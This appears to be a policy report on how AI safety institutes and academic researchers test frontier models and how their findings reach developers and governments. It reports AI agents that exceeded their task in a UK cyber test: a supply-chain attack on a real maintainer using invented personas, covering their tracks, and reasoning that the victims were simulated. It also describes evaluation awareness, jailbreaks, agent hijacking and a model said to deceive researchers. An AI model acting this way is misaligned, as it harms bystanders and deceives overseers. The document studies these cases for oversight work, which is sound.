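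This is close to the worst case. The 96% measures how often the model considered whether it was in a test, not how much that changed its behaviour. A model can consider the possibility, decide it probably isn't being tested, and carry on as usual. It can also be certain that it is in a test and behave exactly as it would elsewhere, which is what Anthropic asks of its models.

Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to that. Using tools that read the model's internal activations, it found signs in 43% of its automated audits that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, neither readers nor institutes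 can correct the test results for evaluation awareness.

Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. If the model treats the people and computers it encounters as simulated, it may do things to them that it would not do to real ones. Testers might then dismiss an attack as harmless behaviour in a simulation, but in a July 2026 UK AISI case the people were real.

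### The cyber test that attacked real people

The incident took place from 25 to 28 July, and UK AISI made it public on 4 August. The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, and ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Testers had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents access to the open internet, as was normal in the institute's cyber tests.

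In ten of the runs, agents went outside the challenge and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. The agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When somebody confronted the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

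UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July. The institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance and could easily have been worse.

UK AISI had given the agents the internet connection for downloading tools, so they had not escaped from anything. Some of the instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going outside their limits. But agents also went outside their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

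This incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt, although the law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspected that it and similar incidents were meant to show off the developers' models. GitHub, the website where the project was kept, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules, and much of UK AISI's report is about its own mistakes. The security company Irregular also had this problem, and on 29 July it told OpenAI about an incident in its tests of OpenAI's models.

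### Did Mythos 5 know that the people were real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. UK AISI and Anthropic both investigated whether this was an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the progress summary the model had been working from to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model carry on in a simulation, and separately asked it whether the attack would hurt anyone.

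As the summary included more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking, and did so in every run when the summary contained 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often bad. It inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training models to complete tasks encourages it, but they had too little information about the training to be sure.

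The researchers then gave eight models 100 simulated challenges with similar temptations. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8% and 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less.

Two of those low scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 never delivered any code, but when it gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable version might get past. Opus 5.5 never delivered any either, and it mostly cited the limits of its task or the harm it might do, which is more encouraging. But newer Anthropic models were also far more likely to suspect an alignment evaluation than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Better training and better detection of tests would produce the same score. The institute says it cannot confidently attribute the low score to training, and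 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree on this point.

The 32% figure for GPT-6 Astra may err in the other direction. In 89% of runs, the model wrote that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet, though its attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

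### The missing threat model

UK AISI designed the test to find out what a capable criminal attacker could do with this model and an internet connection. The test itself also created a threat, which has all the usual parts of a threat model.

| Part | In UK AISI's test |
|---|---|
| Actor | The agent being tested |
| Aim | To find the protected data |
| Route | The open internet, then other people's software |
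| Obstacles | The agent's training and the vigilance of strangers |
| What the testers added | No cyber filters, faulty instructions in some runs, and no rule against targeting outsiders |
| Harm | Malicious code in software that other people use |

The sandbox was designed to protect UK AISI's own systems, and did so, but it was not designed to protect anyone else. The institute had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also had not thought it necessary to tell a model with alignment training not to interfere with third parties.

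By 25 July, enough was known to fill in most of that table. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". UK AISI had just announced that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's own safety tests. The warning from Hugging Face came too late for a careful redesign, but it was a good reason to switch off the internet connection for a few days.

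UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly and require testers to justify it each time. It would monitor tests as they ran and be able to block an agent that went out of bounds. It would also design tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and check that the intended solution works. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) said that the institute had made the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. It described these changes as the first phase of the work.

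Of the three changes, the control on internet access is probably the most dependable. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may be misled by it. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed a similar incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A blocked connection stops the agent regardless of its reasoning, provided that the testers have blocked the right connections.

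## What do academic researchers contribute?

Researchers outside government and the AI companies have tried to estimate how much harm a model's capabilities will cause, which no one can determine by testing the model alone. For example, UK AISI can report that a model crossed a simulated network in six attempts out of ten, but a health minister would also want to know how many more hospitals will suffer attacks as a result. These researchers also run their own tests and look for gaps in other people's threat models. Many work at non-profits, often with university colleagues.

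### From test scores to damage

A team led by SaferAI, a Paris non-profit, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to the most sophisticated espionage, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For each kind, the team estimated the four numbers in the earlier harm formula, first for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They split the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' tactics.

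The hard part was turning a test score into a change in those numbers. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, the team invited 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts looked at tasks of increasing difficulty from two public hacking tests and estimated how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could do the task. With ten numbers and five tasks, each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each. They then discussed their disagreements online and made their estimates again. A computer drew random values from the resulting ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible yearly losses.

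Getting estimates from human experts takes weeks or months, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts for all nine scenarios. By its estimates, the best AI available in October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of them.

In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to make the world safer. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down, which is at least possible. But some of the decrease came from the arithmetic. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team calculated the average as:

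(lowest + 4 × likeliest + highest) ÷ 6

A simulated expert who thinks AI will attract more gangs can still lower the average estimate by giving a narrower range than the baseline. For example, the baseline might be at least 1 gang, most likely 2 and at most 39, for an average of 8. If the expert's estimate is at least 2, most likely 3 and at most 4, the most likely number rises but the average falls to 3. The simulated experts often did give much narrower ranges than the baseline in these two scenarios.

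Where the team had both kinds of estimate, the humans expected far larger increases in damage, sometimes more than ten times larger. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low. The humans made mistakes too. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer however hard the task was.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their models are more useful for showing what to measure. None of the four factors was the main cause of the extra damage across all the scenarios, which is another reason not to test only the chance of success. A critic who rejects the total can also point to the estimate that seems wrong, which a rating of "low" doesn't allow.

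Researchers can also use institutes' results in such risk models. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study with eleven experts, used the British and American institutes' tests to place existing AI models on its scale. It estimated that those AI models might raise a criminal group's chance of success with malware by 5–10%. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies a similar approach to biological attacks and draws on historical cases.

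### Forecasting an epidemic

There is much less history to draw on for AI-assisted epidemics, so researchers ask for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then did so again under various assumptions. These are the median expert's answers:

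| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards against jailbreaks, closed leading models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is equivalent to an average of at least 1,200 extra deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). The last row is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that the leading models are closed. On cyber tasks at least, open-weight models now catch up with closed ones within months.

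Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025, according to tests by the institute and SecureBio.

Later forecasts were no higher, although they should have been much higher if that ability really makes an epidemic five times as likely. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters after o3's result. The median chance they gave of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the two groups of forecasters were different, but people may find an ability more alarming when it is hypothetical than after it has arrived.

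The outcome in 2028 will hardly show whether the forecasts were accurate, because even at 1.5% a year, such an epidemic would happen only about once in 67 years. Parry and colleagues therefore also asked for a forecast of the Active Site laboratory trial's result, which they could check within months.

| | Success with the internet alone | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
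| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the predictions furthest from the result. Only 17 virologists made predictions, and for only one trial, but a developer that asks virologists how well novices will do should probably ask some good forecasters too.

Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak after seeing the result, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%. Respondents said they would put the chance at 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Before paying for another trial, a developer or government can use these forecasts to judge roughly how much the result should matter.

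### Novices at a computer

Much of the work of planning a biological attack is done on a computer, where the laboratory trial's low success rates don't apply. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this part of the work in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and found the fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier. The team came mainly from SecureBio, two universities and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers.

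Fifty-seven biology novices took part in the study. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People working with AI could put the same question to several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the answers.

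The confidence interval for the fourfold gain was 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices who used them. People may get more out of the same models as they learn to use them, so a trial's result can become outdated even without a new model.

Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used to cause harm, despite the models' safeguards. This is a useful finding about what ordinary users can get, but it is self-reported, and some participants had experience testing language models. The written results also depend heavily on ten people.

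### More dangerous than what?

In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that many warnings about open-weight models lacked a comparison. They wanted researchers to measure "marginal risk", the extra risk from open models compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. A complete analysis, they said, should cover six things:

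1. the threat and who is behind it
2. how large the risk already is without open models
3. the existing defences
4. the evidence that open models add to the risk
5. how easily new defences could deal with the addition
6. the uncertainties and assumptions

They applied this list to seven studies and found six incomplete. They were careful to add that an incomplete study could still be right.

The argument doesn't always favour open models. Kapoor and colleagues judged their marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But they judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to produce than Photoshop had, and there were already victims.

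Later evidence has weakened the case for complacency about biological risk from language models. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which the models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for an attack. Studies by Zhang and colleagues and by UK AISI have since found large advantages in biology tasks done on a computer. For laboratory work, the Active Site trial found no clear advantage in mid-2025, so part of the original argument held up for longer.

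The low rating for software flaws is also out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find flaws automatically. UK AISI has since found open models that perform about as well as closed models released only months earlier, at a small fraction of the price. The point about defenders is still valid, since a hospital can use these models to find its own flaws before criminals do.

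A more basic objection is that the comparison can hide a growing danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect when developers keep changing the baseline. Suppose that each of five new models adds 10% to the risk left by the one before:

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

Each developer can truthfully say it contributed little, even though the risk has grown by 61%. Kapoor and colleagues' list prevents this only if someone also keeps an old baseline for comparison.

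Developers of open models now use the marginal-risk argument themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2. They weigh the benefits of openness against marginal risk, but accept that open models need more cautious thresholds because nobody can recall a model after release. They leave out loss of control because they say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That seems too quick, since a closed model that tried to spread beyond its developer's control would first have to steal its own weights, whereas an open one could download them.

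### How the work reaches governments

Governments set the questions for some of this research. UK AISI's grants of up to £200,000 let outsiders work on the institute's problems without leaving their jobs. Institutes also commission work under contract. Other researchers move into government, on secondment or permanently, as the Cambridge and Oxford professors did when they joined UK AISI's predecessor.

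The EU AI Office puts some of its risk modelling out to tender and runs workshops for a network of evaluators. Its staff helped to write *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) with researchers from SaferAI, METR, RAND, Cambridge and elsewhere. The staff contributed in a personal capacity, so the paper isn't EU policy. But the AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, so methods its staff favour could become obligations more easily than methods the British institute favours.

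A consortium at NIST in the United States began with more than 200 organisations. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American institute and now runs an AI company, recalls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the consortium spread good practice on child safety, biodefence and the labelling of AI-made material.

Academic researchers contribute most widely through the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. Australia's representative, for example, was a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The panel gives technical feedback, but the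 writers have full discretion over the content. Governments have more power over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line. The AI report makes no specific policy recommendations, which may be one reason so many governments can support it.

The 2026 edition notes that several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. It reports that criminals and state-linked hackers already use AI, but leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. It also found in February that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving. By the end of July, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and attacked strangers during a UK AISI test. Neither incident amounted to loss of control on the scale the report discussed, but annual reports become outdated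 quickly.

A UN scientific panel released its own preliminary report in July. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, warns in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that "science currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so governments should be wary of treating the two reports as entirely separate opinions.

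Tracing a particular study to a particular policy is much harder. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, Congress had a bipartisan bill to require the screening of DNA orders. The forecasters had rated this measure highly, but Congress may well have acted for other reasons.

### What outsiders can test

The institutes get models before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, while most academics have to wait for the public product. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the product's safety measures can make some research impossible, and that companies regularly retire old models, so nobody can repeat the experiments done on them. Some companies run programmes that offer researchers free credits or wider access, but the company chooses who gets in.

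Terms of service are another obstacle because they can forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which is what a red team does. An institute has the developer's permission, but an academic who tries the same attack without it may lose the account and perhaps face a lawsuit. Researchers have therefore proposed a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Companies would still need a way to recognise criminals who claim to be researchers. If a university or other independent body vetted the applicants, companies couldn't use that problem as an excuse to exclude their critics.

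Tse and colleagues note that researchers can study the internals of open-weight models and attack them with the same tools that criminals would use. The results may not hold for the strongest closed models, though.

Academic researchers can do some useful work without access to a model. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks to find changes that the companies did not disclose. One company's threshold for AI research had covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, so the threshold no longer gives advance warning. Another company, xAI, had set a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a particular test, but replaced it with a general promise to judge whether risks were acceptable.

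### Who pays, and who can publish

Researchers who need special access or a lot of money may come to depend on the companies they study. The Active Site trial used models without safety classifiers, and Hong and colleagues thank staff at six AI companies for help with its design and operations. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that commented on the design and authorised publication.

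Hong and colleagues' result seems to suit the industry, so readers might distrust it. But the team registered their main measure of success before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. An independent statistician assigned the participants, and the funders had no authority over the design. These precautions make it hard to distort a result, but they do much less to address bias in the choice of question, or the studies that never happen because no company will provide the model. Researchers who hope for access to a company's next model also have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

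A common answer is that outside researchers can at least publish their work. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*, CAISI has stopped releasing its reports, and the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI in August 2026 but kept the text private. Zhang and colleagues could report that novices easily got past safeguards without needing a minister's approval. Murray and colleagues could publish numbers they distrusted so that others could correct them, which would be awkward for a government body.

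Taylor wants CAISI to publish some of its evaluations alongside the classified ones, starting with subjects such as biodefence. Taylor answers the objection that this would help adversaries by comparing the evaluations to the algorithms that protect federal computer systems, which are also public. The comparison is limited because test questions lose their value once they are public, while a good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works. CAISI could still publish its methods and results and keep the questions secret. Academics can do the same, but only for models they can test.

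## What do developers and policymakers change because of the findings?

The best-documented changes date from the summer of 2025. On 12 September that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each described how UK AISI and CAISI had tested their safeguards, what kinds of weaknesses the testers had found, and how the companies had responded.

### The safeguard tests of 2025

Anthropic let both institutes attack several early versions of its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, before it released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave the testers versions of its models with protection ranging from none to full, so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to better-defended ones. It also told them which weaknesses it already knew about and gave them its detailed rules on what to block. At critical times, the company and the testers were in touch every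 day.

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two separate projects. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with reduced safeguards, and its internal rules on biology. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse, and switched off some protections so they could examine others separately. CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT agent. It had early access to learn how the system worked, but red-teamed the version OpenAI had already released.

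The table shows the main weaknesses in general terms. Anthropic did not say which of the two institutes found which.

| Weakness | Testers | What the company did | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in ChatGPT agent | CAISI | Fixed them | Within one business day |
| Universal jailbreaks that OpenAI's monitors missed | UK AISI | Used them to improve and measure the monitors | May to August 2025 |
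| Product settings that let harmful material avoid moderation | UK AISI | Changed the settings | May to August 2025 |
| Hidden instructions that misled Anthropic's filters | Both institutes | Patched the filters | No date given |
| Disguised harmful requests | Both institutes | Improved detection | No date given |
| A universal jailbreak that exposed a wider weakness | Both institutes | Redesigned the safeguards | No date given |
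| A universal jailbreak that an automated system had refined | Both institutes | Was still using it to improve safeguards | September 2025 |

OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT agent is the easiest change to credit to an institute. CAISI found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. The combined attack could have let someone control the computer systems that the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. It worked about half the time. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, an attacker who could make three attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of:

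1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

OpenAI fixed the flaws quickly, but it had already released the product to customers. CAISI's work made the product safer but did not affect the decision to release it.

Anthropic's redesign was probably the more important change. A patch stops one attack, and an attacker may need only a small variation to get past it. Anthropic decided that patching the jailbreak would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks.

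OpenAI gave the clearest account of retesting, in which UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week while OpenAI prepared and released ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in policy enforcement and some to further training of its filters.

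By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI had exempted the testers from its bans, but it would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

This argument is good when the attacker works alone and experiments on OpenAI's own service, but weaker when the attacker gets a finished jailbreak from someone else. The stronger safeguards also did not solve the problem for long. Five months after the companies published their accounts, UK AISI announced its automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

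Anthropic said the institutes had also questioned its assumptions about evidence, monitoring after release and rapid response, and had helped identify where its threat models might need more support. Anthropic didn't name any threat model it had rewritten as a result.

### "Dozens" of vulnerabilities

Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite DSIT (2026), the UK science department's annual report for the year to March 2026, for the claim that UK AISI has found "dozens of vulnerabilities" through pre-deployment evaluations. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department, also gave no exact figure when he told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had found "a large number" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

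The dozen or more reports to OpenAI in the summer of 2025 fell within that year, so if the department counted them, one project with one company could account for a good part of the total. The "dozens" could also range from a badly worded filter rule to a flaw that exposed every user.

A falling count would be hard to interpret too, because it might mean that safeguards had improved or that the institute had tested fewer models or spent less time on each. The effort needed to break a model is more informative. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI said that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but that one model had taken about 40 times as much effort to break as another. Developers can therefore make their models much harder to break, even if none has yet built a safeguard that UK AISI could not defeat.

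### Fixes to the models of 2026

System cards are a natural place to record what an institute found, what the developer changed and whether the change worked. But readers can't tell from the general description of outside testing in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 which findings led to which changes.

The case of Mythos 5 comes closest to a complete example of a finding, a fix and a successful retest. After Mythos 5 attacked real people in UK AISI's cyber test, a newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never delivered malicious code in the institute's simulations. However, nobody has shown that there was a fix, since Opus 5.5 might have recognised the test.

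Anthropic had other reasons to act besides UK AISI's incident. On 30 July it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it later announced changes to its alignment and security work. Even if those changes explain Opus 5.5's behaviour, outsiders can't tell how much UK AISI contributed to them.

A second test also does not always check whether a fix worked. When UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it found that the model was better at carrying out attacks rather than safer.

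### Who decides whether to release a model?

The developer decides what to change in response to the findings. UK AISI's role is to "recommend risk mitigations", in Narayan's words, so Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving the institute access.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also went on sale that month. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The institute may have told OpenAI sooner, but customers were already using the model when the public learned of the finding.

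On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

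The timing of the two announcements is not evidence that UK AISI influenced OpenAI's decision. Both were about models that exceeded their instructions, but UK AISI's published finding was about the model already on sale, and OpenAI stopped the next one after its own tests.

The case shows that a bad test result can stop a release, even when the company expects the model to be a major improvement. A developer that acts on its own tests might also act on an institute's. OpenAI's testers may also have learned from the institutes' methods, although that influence would be almost impossible to trace. The case doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI's tests were reassuring and UK AISI's were not.

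Tests more often change the conditions of a release than delay it. For example, all three major companies had added biological safeguards by early 2026, according to techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's September 2025 account describes delaying a model because of an institute's findings.

### From findings to policy

Ministers can act on a finding without a developer's agreement. The clearest British example came on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham had UK AISI publish its directors' letter to him, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI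 could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

That day Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was nearing a point where AI could improve itself without human direction. He called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would pursue one during its 2027 G20 presidency. UK AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

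The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) attributes Burnham's concern to his recent conversations with UK AISI and the leaders of AI companies. He had spoken to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic two days earlier. Amodei had been calling on governments to "pace the frontier" since September. The institute's advice therefore contributed to what Burnham said, as did advice from the companies it assesses.

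Burnham had already promised in a speech at the United Nations on 22 September to work towards standards for the most capable AI systems, so the letter can't have started the policy. It may have made him treat the policy as more urgent, or given him an official document to justify what he already wanted to do.

Burnham's other announcements that day responded to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He ordered a review of every government department's cyber defences. Investigators had not finished, but the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. UK AISI had been reporting rapid gains in AI's cyber abilities for years, and those reports may have helped officials recognise what had happened, but the Prime Minister's Office gave the attack as the reason for the review.

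A cross-party group of MPs also cited incidents when it argued for new laws. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) blamed a loss of public trust on AI agents that had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. Politicians can easily explain why they responded to an incident, because it has a date and a victim, but rising test scores give them no obvious day to act.

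### What happened to the Trends Report?

In December 2025, UK AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of evaluations, to help policymakers see how AI capabilities were changing. Most of AISI's earlier findings had been about one model or one method. The report put several years of models on the same charts, which showed, for example, that models had gone from being unable to solve AISI's hardest cyber tasks in 2023 to partly solving them in 2025.

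The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the report will "inform policy decisions" and guide work with developers, and that UK AISI's findings help companies decide how to release models. It gives no example of a decision that a finding changed. The government's accompanying announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), adds that the institute was already helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used. The tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards support that claim, but they are evidence for the effect of the institute's private work with developers, not of publishing a report.

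The Budget of late 2026 provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The funding came after the Trends Report, but also after a year of serious incidents and much more capable models. No public document links the money to a particular finding, and the announcement does not show how much will pay for testing.

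### Guidance that nobody has to follow

In October 2026, UK AISI moved from describing risks to suggesting how developers should address them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their models. The gap is especially serious because risks now appear during a model's development. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent harm that an agent causes during training or an earlier test.

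The problem had come up that summer, when OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra because of its cyber abilities and UK AISI's own test went wrong. On 1 October, eleven days before the guidance came out, AISI said that its incident was one of several across the industry and that together they showed the need for robust security during development and research.

The incidents may therefore have influenced the guidance, but it had other origins too. AISI presents the guidance as part of its work on the prime minister's promise at the United Nations, and says that it draws on three years of testing. The guidance can be linked to that testing as a whole, but not to a single finding.

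The effect on developers is even harder to see. UK AISI hopes to agree on good practice with the companies rather than impose requirements, and that practice could later become the basis for formal standards. A developer that adopts a recommendation next year might do so because of the guidance, because of an accident of its own or because it had already planned to.

The American institute's public guidance is also hard to trace to particular findings. CAISI released the second draft of its guide to misuse risk in January 2025, six months before it found the flaws in ChatGPT agent, so the draft can't have been a response to them. NIST's current draft on measuring uplift deals with a different problem. After the ChatGPT agent tests, OpenAI said that new best practices would be needed where AI security and ordinary computer security meet. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote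 Secure AI Innovation* (2025), NIST said only that CAISI and UK AISI were "working towards best practices" in measurement and standards.

In July 2026, AISI announced the international network's first guide to good practice, which might include lessons from ChatGPT agent. But the guide is about how to run tests, so it will first affect the quality of later findings.

### Why credit is hard to assign

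Four organisations issued statements about the 2025 safeguard tests, but only the two companies gave details, and UK AISI and NIST referred readers to the companies' accounts. OpenAI included UK AISI's opinion of its safeguards, and nothing suggests that either company misdescribed the work. But the companies chose which examples to publish, and CAISI has since stopped releasing its own reports.

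The examples that developers chose to publish are successes. OpenAI said exactly how long its fastest repair took but gave no times for the others. It explained what "some" of UK AISI's reports had led to, but didn't say whether any had led to nothing. A company could publish the same examples whether it had fixed 12 of 12 flaws or 12 of 60.

Even a full list of fixes would not show whether the developer would have found the flaws without the institute. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report weaknesses. Like a model's uplift, an institute's contribution is only what it adds to what was already available.

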